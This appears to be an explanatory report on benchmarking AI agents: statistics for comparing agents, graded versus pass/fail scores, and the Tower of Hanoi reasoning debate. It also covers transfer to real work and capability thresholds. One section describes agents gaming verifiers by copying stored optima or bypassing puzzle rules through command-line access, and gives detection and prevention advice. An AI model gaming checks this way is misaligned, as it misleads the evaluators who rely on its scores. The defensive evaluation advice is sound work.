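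Whether to apply the correction depends on the claim. If the claim is that one agent is better at the ten AlgoWorlds families, the families are fixed, so only the variation within them matters. If the claim is about optimization problems in general, the ten families are a small sample. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, advises evaluators to state the target population, the source of uncertainty and the smallest difference that matters. Huang compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified and required a lead of at least two points to call one agent better than another. Of the 45 pairs, 39 were too close or too uncertain to call, and after correcting for the 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

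The correction matters because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false result. Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* and found at least one false difference 19% of the time when testing all six pairs at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of pairs, which lowered the rate to 4.2%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Among six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

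An evaluator can then publish tiers instead of exact ranks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference between any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equal, since the benchmark may be too small to show a difference. To claim that two agents are equivalent, an evaluator must show that the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin fixed in advance.

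Removing instances that every agent passes doesn't help either. When Liu and colleagues dropped the tasks that the top twenty all passed or all failed, the spread of the top thirty's scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighbouring pair differed significantly. A paired test already ignores instances with equal results, so the evaluator needs new instances on which the agents differ.

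### What to report

A mean graded score leaves out a lot. Suppose agent P scores 0.9 on all ten instances, while agent Q finds the optimum on nine and gives an infeasible answer on the tenth:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible answers | 100% | 90% |
| Optimal answers | 0% | 90% |
| Mean graded score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pass rate if passing means scoring at least 0.8 | 100% | 90% |
| Pass rate if passing means scoring at least 0.95 | 0% | 90% |

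As with GLM and DeepSeek on AlgoWorlds, the better choice depends partly on whether the user can retry after a failure. For scores between 0 and 1, the mean equals the area under a curve of the pass rate against the pass mark. P's curve stays at 100% up to a pass mark of 0.9 and then drops to zero, while Q's stays at 90% throughout. These very different curves have the same area, so publishing the whole curve is more informative than publishing the mean.

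Real agents can also rank differently by the two measures. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on planning problems such as scheduling and routing. On the medium-difficulty tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed 36.59% and had a mean quality score of 0.25, while GLM 5.1 passed 31.71% and had a mean of 0.29. The difference in pass rates is only two tasks out of 41, from one run each, so it doesn't show which agent is better.

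For a problem with a known optimum, an evaluator should report at least five results together:

- the share of feasible answers
- the share of optimal answers
- the mean graded score, with the lower anchor and the score of a random or simple method
- all three of these at each difficulty level
- the cost per run, in money, tokens and time.

The first three need confidence intervals. The evaluator should also decide before the test whether a run that times out counts as a failure.

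Cost can separate agents with similar scores. The top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 form a single tier by pass rate, but Dong and colleagues found that median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47 among the four with known prices. They advise against combining cost and quality into one number, because the result depends on an arbitrary weighting of the two. On ALE-Bench, changing the weight of cost from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs.

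The report should name the model and its scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and controls its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on SWE-bench Verified with nine scaffolds, and Liu and colleagues found that its pass rate varied by 29.8 points between them. Different teams built these agents at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole range, but readers can't predict the score well from the model's name alone.

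### When pass/fail should be the main result

A report should give the pass rate first when only a complete answer is usable. A proof with one false step is invalid, so a score of 0.95 would measure progress towards a proof. That score may be useful to a developer, but someone who needs the proof wants to know how often the agent produces a valid one.

The pass rate should also be reported first when someone has fixed a threshold in advance for a practical reason. Suppose a delivery company will use an agent only if at least 95% of its plans cost no more than 2% above the optimum. If 90% of the plans are 0.2% above the optimum and the other 10% are 8% above it, the average gap is just under 1%, but the agent fails the company's test because only 90% of its plans are within the 2% limit. Even if every plan passes, the company needs to test the agent on 59 independent instances to be 95% confident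 that the true pass rate is above 95%.

Where an agent has to succeed every time, the most relevant result is the share of instances it passes on every one of several attempts. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model DeepSWE-preview, run with one scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. An average over the five attempts, whether of passes or of graded scores, would not show that inconsistency.

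## Ways the score can misstate what an agent can do

Even if a verifier judges every answer correctly, people can misinterpret the scores. A 2025 study reported that leading language models scored zero on larger versions of four simple puzzles, and researchers disagreed about what the zeros meant.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, tested models on puzzles whose size depends on a single number, *N*:

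- **Tower of Hanoi.** *N* disks of different sizes sit in a stack on one of three pegs. The solver moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.
- **Checker Jumping.** *N* red and *N* blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours. They swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves.
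- **River Crossing.** *N* actors and their *N* agents (the theatrical kind) cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The solver rearranges *N* blocks from one set of stacks into another, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main comparison tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts per puzzle without tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator then carried out the moves. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

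On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and beyond a certain size all the models scored about zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. On River Crossing, most failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, and they did no better when the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle.

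Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that can't manage an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

### Answers that don't fit and puzzles with no solution

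The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the paper a joke filled with errors, but some of its objections are easy to check. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks takes about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit. The original study included puzzles with 13 or more disks, so every model was certain to fail them.

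Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the token limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus makes the same point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and Lawsen also acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit.

A model may also skip writing out a long answer even if it has room. Chan (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why the models wrote less on larger puzzles.

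Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first illegal move usually came early, around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten disks. This is further evidence against lack of space as the cause of the failures, but a model that had given up and written a careless list would also make an early mistake. An evaluator has to read the replies to tell whether a model tried and failed or gave up. Shin (2025), in a review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, criticizes the study for not describing what the models were doing when they began to write less.

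The River Crossing puzzles had a more basic fault, because those with six or more pairs had no solution. The boat held three people in every puzzle with four or more pairs, which is too few to get six pairs across. Even a perfect solver would have scored zero on the unsolvable puzzles. The evaluators could have discovered this with a short program, because 12 people and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 8,192 ways. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped these puzzles, and noted that most of the models had already failed at three pairs.

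In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Lawsen notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, while finding a nearly shortest one is easy. A model that followed the instructions could therefore have worked on a much harder problem for no extra credit.

### A collapse that a constant error rate predicts

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the study didn't compare its results with what compounding errors alone would produce. A model with a 99.99% chance of getting each move right would complete all 8,191 moves of a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi only 44% of the time.

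In the study, DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts and the nine-disk puzzle in none. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, so if the risk of error was the same for every move, the model's error rate was about 0.67% per move. At that rate, it would solve the nine-disk puzzle, which takes 511 moves, in about 3.3% of attempts, and there would be a 43% chance that all 25 attempts fail. A fall to zero at nine disks is therefore quite likely even if the model's reasoning does not change.

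Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1 also failed when they made it always choose its most likely next token, and that it failed one disk earlier. But this setting removes only the randomness in the model's choices. The most likely move can still be wrong, so errors can still accumulate.

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results. It would put the first mistake at about the same point in every long solution, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. Chan's observation that the model stopped working out its answers is one possible explanation for the earlier failures on the larger puzzle.

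### What the models could do with code

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable success rate. The algorithm is in many textbooks, so this test mainly shows that the models can recall it.

Khan and colleagues give the example of a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. OpenAI's o4-mini, with access to Python, began with a flawed plan, simulated the plan, found the flaw, and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but submitted a flawed plan without noticing. Both models had solved puzzles with up to five pairs by writing a program that searched through the possible moves. Without tools, o4-mini solved only trivial cases and sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". These are accounts of individual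 conversations, so they show what o4-mini could do but not how often it does so.

Shojaee and colleagues, like Marcus, defend the ban on tools by comparing it to a teacher who may ask students to integrate by hand, even though software could do it, to test their understanding. That is a good reason to withhold tools, but as with AlgoWorlds, the score is then a poor measure of what agents can do with tools.

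Including an algorithm in the prompt didn't help, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. This finding is harder to dismiss, but it has two weaknesses. Shin notes that the prompt only told the models they "can" use the algorithm, so they may not have used it. Also, the algorithm for Checker Jumping is a general search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to find the solution, so that puzzle doesn't test execution alone.

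### Replications with shorter answers

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, and each new prompt continued from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks.

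The researchers conclude that the answer's length is not the main difficulty. Their result rules out the output limit as the cause, but not compounding errors, because splitting the answer into stages doesn't correct mistakes, and one wrong move at any stage can still ruin the attempt.

When River Crossing was tested using only puzzles that have a solution, the results were very different. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models Apple tested had failed to solve. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Even in 2025, therefore, not all reasoning models showed the early failure on River Crossing.

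These results also show that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty across puzzles, just as the number of clauses is for logic formulas, which eventually get easier again as clauses are added. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which analyses the same four puzzles, argues that how well a model can learn a puzzle also depends on how many moves are available at each point and how local their effects are.

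An evaluator can separate the effect of a puzzle's size from the effect of the answer's length by asking for only part of the solution. A prompt in *LEAD* (2026) gives the model a position from the middle of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle instead of asking it to solve all of it. A prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) explains the rule for choosing each move and asks for only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle. If accuracy over 30 moves fell as the evaluator added disks, the size of the puzzle would itself be affecting accuracy. If accuracy stayed the same, failures on complete solutions would more likely come from their length.

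### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports a complete solution to the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The work used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning.

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for the whole puzzle, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong. It kept calling the model for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

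If each reply is correct with probability *p* and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, then an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The model made an error in roughly one reply in a thousand. With *p* = 0.999, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving all 20 disks |
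|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model tended to make the same mistake at a particular position, more votes wouldn't help. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in both of two runs. In the full solution, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

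The whole system produced this result, not the model alone. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined what counted as a step, and a program outside the model passed each position to the next call and counted the votes. Without voting, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has an even chance of making about 693 moves without an error, enough for nine disks but not for ten. The result doesn't show that gpt-4.1-mini can plan a solution, although Meyerson and colleagues say they chose the strategy that models most often suggest on their own.

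The experiment is still relevant to single models, because the error rate per move stayed nearly constant as the researchers added disks. Larger puzzles therefore don't make individual moves harder, at least for a model that knows the strategy and sees only the current position. So the models in the Apple study more likely failed because mistakes accumulated over a long answer, or because they stopped trying, than because they couldn't understand a puzzle with eight disks.

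### Near misses without value

Graded scoring would have replaced some of the zeros in the Apple study with partial credit, but the credit could have been misleading too. The shortest solution for three disks has seven moves, here from peg A to peg C:

| Move | Correct list | Wrong first move | Wrong last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small disk to C | **small disk to B** | small disk to C |
| 2 | medium disk to B | medium disk to B | medium disk to B |
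| 3 | small disk to B | small disk to B | small disk to B |
| 4 | large disk to C | large disk to C | large disk to C |
| 5 | small disk to A | small disk to A | small disk to A |
| 6 | medium disk to C | medium disk to C | medium disk to C |
| 7 | small disk to C | small disk to C | **small disk to B** |

Both faulty lists match the correct one in six moves out of seven. The first list's second move is illegal because it puts the medium disk on the small one, so the attempt ends there, still seven moves from the goal, as at the start. The other list ends one move from the goal. Both lists would get the same score if it were based on matching moves. On longer puzzles, a list could be 99% correct and still stop at its first move.

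Counting the moves before the first illegal one distinguishes these two lists, but it also rewards legal moves that lead nowhere. A program that moved the smallest disk back and forth forever would never break a rule. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, the pair made legal moves but went in circles in most attempts, and they began to struggle at only four disks. Counting the moves still needed to reach the goal, as the maze test with locked doors does, would avoid rewarding such moves.

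A small optimality gap can be just as uninformative. Suppose an agent has to choose the most valuable load of parcels within a van's weight limit. A simple greedy rule is to load parcels in order of value per kilogram until the next one doesn't fit. The loaded parcels plus that next one are worth at least as much as the best possible load, so the rule falls short of the optimum by at most the value of one parcel. If the van holds 500 parcels of similar value, the gap is at most about 0.2%, so an agent could score 0.998 just by sorting the parcels and loading them in order. If the van holds only 20, the gap could be as large as 5%, so an agent that always used this rule would probably seem to improve as the problem grew.

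### Testing whether partial credit tracks ability

The easiest test is to score a few simple programs the same way as the agents. For the van, these could be the greedy rule and a program that loads items at random. For the Tower of Hanoi, they could be a program that makes random legal moves and the program that moves one disk back and forth. If an agent scores no higher than these programs, its partial credit isn't evidence of planning. The evaluator can then use the best simple program's score as the lower anchor.

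Beating a simple program still doesn't show that partial credit predicts success. To test that, the evaluator can:

1. Record the agents' partial scores on instances that none of them solves completely.
2. Measure how often the same agents fully solve slightly easier instances, or the original ones with a larger budget.
3. Check whether the agents with higher partial scores also have higher success rates.

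The evaluator can repeat the comparison when new versions of the agents come out. If the agents that had high partial scores are no more likely than the others to succeed later, the partial score is measuring something else, such as how carefully an agent follows the rules.

The Apple study's data allow a rough version of this test. Averaged over all sizes, the reasoning models got further before their first illegal move than the models without extended reasoning, which fits their higher success rates on medium puzzles. But on the largest puzzles, where both kinds of model scored about zero, the models without extended reasoning sometimes got further. So this measure of partial credit was least reliable on the puzzles with the lowest pass rates, where an evaluator would need it most.

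### Scores that an agent can game

A verifier checks the answer an agent submits, not how the agent got it. If an agent finds the stored optimum and copies it, the verifier will correctly score the answer as optimal, but that score won't measure how well the agent solves problems.

*Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a crowdsourced collection of misbehavior by AI agents, includes a Tower of Hanoi task with eight disks. The agent gets 20 steps and may submit up to 25 moves at a time, so it can enter the shortest solution in 11 submissions. It also has a command line in the same environment as the program that runs the puzzle, so an evaluator who looked only at the final position of the disks couldn't tell whether the agent had reached it by legal moves.

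A proved optimum gives some protection against gaming, because the verifier can recompute the objective value from the answer, and any result better than the optimum reveals a fault. Running time is easier to distort, because the verifier has to measure it and usually has no proved minimum to compare it with. An evaluator can't immediately tell whether a thousandfold speedup is real or a false measurement.

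Gaming can leave traces in the results. An agent that copies answers may do equally well at every difficulty level, while one that solves the problems should eventually do worse as they get harder. The copying agent may do much better on published instances than on new ones from the same generator, or submit an optimal answer without having read the data it needed. None of these signs is conclusive. In AlgoWorlds, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 found many optimal answers with incomplete data, probably because some of the problems were easy. An evaluator who sees one of these signs should read the full record of the run before deciding what the score means.

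Prevention is more reliable. The evaluator should keep the optimum and the verifier where the agent can't reach them, and generate new instances for each test. If the score depends on running time, the evaluator should measure that time again on a separate machine after the agent has finished, and check the program's output on inputs the agent has never seen.

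## How far scores on algorithmic problems predict real work

An agent that always finds the cheapest assignment of thirty workers to jobs, without cheating, may still be bad at planning a real week's work. Managers rarely have a complete table of prices. One worker may be on leave, another may need training before taking a job, and the manager may care more about keeping an important customer than about saving money. The agent would have to find this out and decide how much each point matters before it had an assignment problem to solve.

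The optimality gap accurately measures how much worse an answer is than the best possible one. Greater accuracy can't establish whether it also measures planning ability, which is a question of what psychologists call construct validity. Running a million problem instances would give a very precise average gap, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles an incomplete request.

Most AI benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Problems with a proved optimum are an extreme case, because proving an optimum requires every rule and number to be written down first.

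### Code that passed its tests but wasn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares two ways of judging the same code. The researchers took 18 real requests for fixes or new features from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis. Each had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks, and the researchers ran its code against the tests the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent never saw these tests.

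The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 57%. The researchers then checked one run for each of 15 tasks by hand and found none with code that the project could accept as it was.

| Problem found by hand | 11 runs that failed the tests | 4 runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
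| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in two. Its function passed the developers' tests and behaved the same way as the developers' own function. But the agent hadn't tested or documented it properly, had broken the project's formatting rules, and hadn't used a library function that already did part of the job. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had worked on, while the developers' function returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what the function should return, and the tests didn't check it.

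The sample is too small to show whether code that passes its tests tends to be better documented, since each run in the last column counts for 25 percentage points. Even if none of four passing runs is ready to use, the true share of passing runs that are ready could be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level.

The researchers also estimated how long a person would need to make each run's code acceptable. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 runs and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. Passing the tests was therefore a sign of more useful work, even though all 15 runs got the same score when readiness was judged pass/fail. METR describes these estimates as very rough, and the people who made them were not the projects' developers.

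The study supports only the narrow conclusion that code which passed these tests often needed more work before anyone could use it. It didn't involve proved optima, and it gives no reason to think that a finer score on the same tests would have helped, since an agent that passed 25 of 26 tests could also have left out the documentation. A verifier for an assignment problem is better than these tests in that it can check every rule in the formal statement, but it can't check a requirement that nobody included there.

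The results may also be unusually poor because both projects are mature and have strict standards, the agent had only basic tools, and the model dates from early 2025.

### Grading what a maintainer would accept

An evaluator can try to put the missing requirements into the score. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, presented a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, would merge the agent's code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the version that followed in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Code that fails any "blocking" criterion scores 0, and other code gets a weighted total of the remaining criteria. Giving 0 to infeasible assignments and grading the rest by cost follows the same structure,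 but in FrontierCode people have to choose the criteria and their weights.

Some criteria cover requirements that the instructions leave out. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should find and fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task in which the agent speeds up a program that decides whether two networks have the same structure. That task may be very hard, but the agent doesn't have to guess the requirements, because the instructions list which kinds of network to support, describe the hidden tests and require a speedup of at least 5,000 times.

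At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. The eight models that Cognition compares on both versions scored within 11 percentage points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Their order also changed, with SWE-2 falling from third to sixth. The same company built both versions with much the same method, and a model still dropped three places, so a model's average score on assignment problems is unlikely to be enough to tell how well it writes code for a real project.

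FrontierCode's criteria are less certain than a proof. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project originally accepted, and checks often found subtle faults in that accepted code. In one check, an agent found a security hole in the accepted code. FrontierCode's users must trust the judgment of the developers who wrote the criteria, whereas anyone can recompute the cost of an assignment and check its certificate.

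### Tasks that are hard to score

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgment in METR's time-horizon update of November 2026. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at these tasks than at coding. The models failed to design any evaluation that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This has worked well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check each attempt. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. A generator of assignment problems with known optima provides unlimited training tasks with answers that are easy to check. High scores on such problems may therefore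 overstate how good a model is at work that no program can check.

"None useful" is a pass/fail result in which every attempt failed, so it can't show whether the designs are improving. Reviewers could instead estimate how many hours of work each design would need before they could use it, as METR did for the code in 2025.

### Evidence of transfer

The most direct test would compare the same models' scores on generated problems and on practical work. Published results rarely allow this. For example, none of the seven models in AlgoWorlds is among the eight in the comparison of FrontierCode versions.

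A high correlation with practical results wouldn't be enough to show that scores on assignment problems measure anything beyond general ability. Newer and larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so these scores would probably also correlate with scores on coding, translation and history quizzes. An evaluator would have to check whether the assignment scores predict practical results among models of similar general ability.

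Training gives stronger evidence because it can change one skill while the rest of the model starts out the same. Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on generated problems, and its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose. This is real transfer, but it doesn't show that the model got better at work with unclear goals.

Results are much worse when the new task also requires the model to work out what the problem is. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained to turn written optimization problems into mathematical ones. They got 80% to 95% right on the usual benchmarks, but only 0% to 5.5% on MIPLIB-NL, which describes 223 industrial problems in ordinary language. Nearly half of the errors on MIPLIB-NL were mistakes in the mathematical model, such as missing constraints. The industrial problems are also far larger, with between a thousand and a million variables,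 so unclear descriptions can't explain the whole drop.

### When the agent has to find the problem first

Fu and colleagues built a benchmark around this difficulty. Each task describes a business problem without mathematical terms and contains a trap for an agent that applies a familiar method. In one task, a company cuts customers' orders from rolls of material. This resembles the textbook cutting-stock problem, in which the solver minimizes waste, but the company ranks waste last. Its priorities are first to fill every order on time, then to avoid substitute materials, and then to move as few rolls as possible between the store and the workshop. The workshop normally holds three rolls, and orders arrive during the day, each with a deadline of 50 or 70 minutes.

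An agent could find a proven optimal solution to the cutting-stock problem and still give a company a bad plan. Suppose three orders for the same material arrive within 20 minutes. An agent that cuts each order immediately may fetch three rolls, while one that waits can fill all three from a single roll. According to Fu and colleagues, plans based on the textbook method often move rolls two to three times as frequently as plans that wait.

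The benchmark scores the mathematical model, the code and the written report, each out of 5, and combines them into a weighted total. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the five AI models tested, scored about 2.9 overall but only about 1.65 for the correctness of its mathematical model. All five were better at writing code that matched their own mathematical model than at choosing the right one, so their code often correctly implemented the wrong model. A verifier that checked the code only against the agent's own equations would have missed errors in the mathematical model.

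The scoring can also penalize an agent for using a simple method that works. In another task, the agent divides a company's engineers between two product lines so that as many pairs as possible who often work together end up on different lines, subject to several staffing rules. The example has 12 engineers and an optimum of 189. Twelve people can be divided between two lines in only 4,096 ways, so an agent can check them all and prove the answer. Yet an agent that does so gets at most 2 points out of 5 for its mathematical model, because the grading criteria require semidefinite relaxation, an advanced method for finding bounds.

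One reason to mark the agent down is that its program also has to work for larger companies, and 60 engineers can be divided in over a quintillion ways. But an evaluator could test this by running the program on 60 engineers. The criteria reserve 2.2 of the 5 points for semidefinite relaxation, so an agent that used a different and equally good method would also lose them. The graded score here partly measures whether the agent prefers the same methods as the designers.

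The study has other limitations. About 40% of the checks relied on a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which may have favoured the work of a related model. Stronger models have also come out since. The main results lack a control in which agents receive the same problems already written as mathematics. Evaluators could run this control, because the benchmark lets them supply the experts' version of any stage. The difference in scores would show how much of the lost score comes from having to find the problem.

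A graded score is easiest to relate to real work when people want the measured quantity for its own sake. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task, but a faster script is useful in itself, and the result is measured in hours of human work.

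### How the choice of problems decides the average

An agent's average score depends on which families of problems the evaluator includes. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on every scheduling problem and 0.5 on every routing problem, and another scores 0.6 on scheduling and 0.7 on routing. If the evaluator uses only these two families, the first agent has the higher average only when more than 40% of the problems are scheduling problems.

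| Families in the benchmark | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three of scheduling, one of routing | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| One of scheduling, three of routing | 0.60 | 0.68 |

More instances would narrow the confidence intervals in both rows, but the two benchmarks would still rank the agents differently. Differences this large are realistic. In AlgoWorlds, nearly all of one model's optimal answers came from three of the ten families.

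An evaluator with a particular use in mind can weight each family of problems by how often it comes up in that use. Otherwise, equal weights are as arbitrary as any others, and the separate family scores are more informative than their average.

The same weakness affects benchmarks with more realistic tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' time horizons were between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer who trained a model on those topics, even for other reasons, could have lengthened its measured horizon without making it better at other work of the same length.

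Averaging over tasks of different lengths has a similar effect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

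*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of agents' attempts at tasks to test several possible explanations for why agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than at others. It found little or no support for any of them, perhaps because the data and the method were too limited. Until someone finds a better explanation, it is hard to predict which tasks agents will find easy, so a high score on ten families of problems is weak evidence about performance on an eleventh.

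### Graded scores as warnings

AI developers also test whether their models are becoming dangerous, such as whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack without help. A graded score can give an earlier warning than a pass rate. Suppose the earlier 20-step task is such an attack, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. An assessor who runs the model five times has a 52% chance of seeing no success. The number of steps completed before the first mistake is more informative, because it averages 7.9 for this model and about 4 for one with 80% accuracy per step.

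This kind of warning can also be false. If the first 15 steps of an attack are routine and the sixteenth needs knowledge that no model has, models will complete more of the attack until they reach that step, then stop improving. An assessor should therefore report where the attempts fail as well as how far they get.

A warning also needs a threshold at which the developer has to act, and the score can't supply one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold based on a graded quantity. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it only if its models' capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI doing research, not to more computing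 power or other inputs.

METR researchers investigated this inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports their central estimate as roughly 2 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3, and adds that AI probably caused most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

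With an interval that wide, either reading could be right, and the answer could depend on the choice of baseline. If the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much was 25% higher than the average for METR's baseline period, the same progress would be only 1.6 times as fast as that rate, which is below the threshold. If AI was already speeding up research during the baseline period, the true increase would be more than twofold. Outsiders can't settle this by checking the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

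Justifying a threshold of 2 requires an argument about consequences, such as how long it takes to prepare, and even a perfect measurement wouldn't provide that. Suppose a developer expects a dangerous capability in 12 months at the old rate of progress and needs eight months to build the safeguards. If progress becomes more than 1.5 times as fast, the developer won't have enough time, so a threshold of 2 would be too high. At METR's central estimate, the developer would have six months, and across the interval it could have between about four and nine months.
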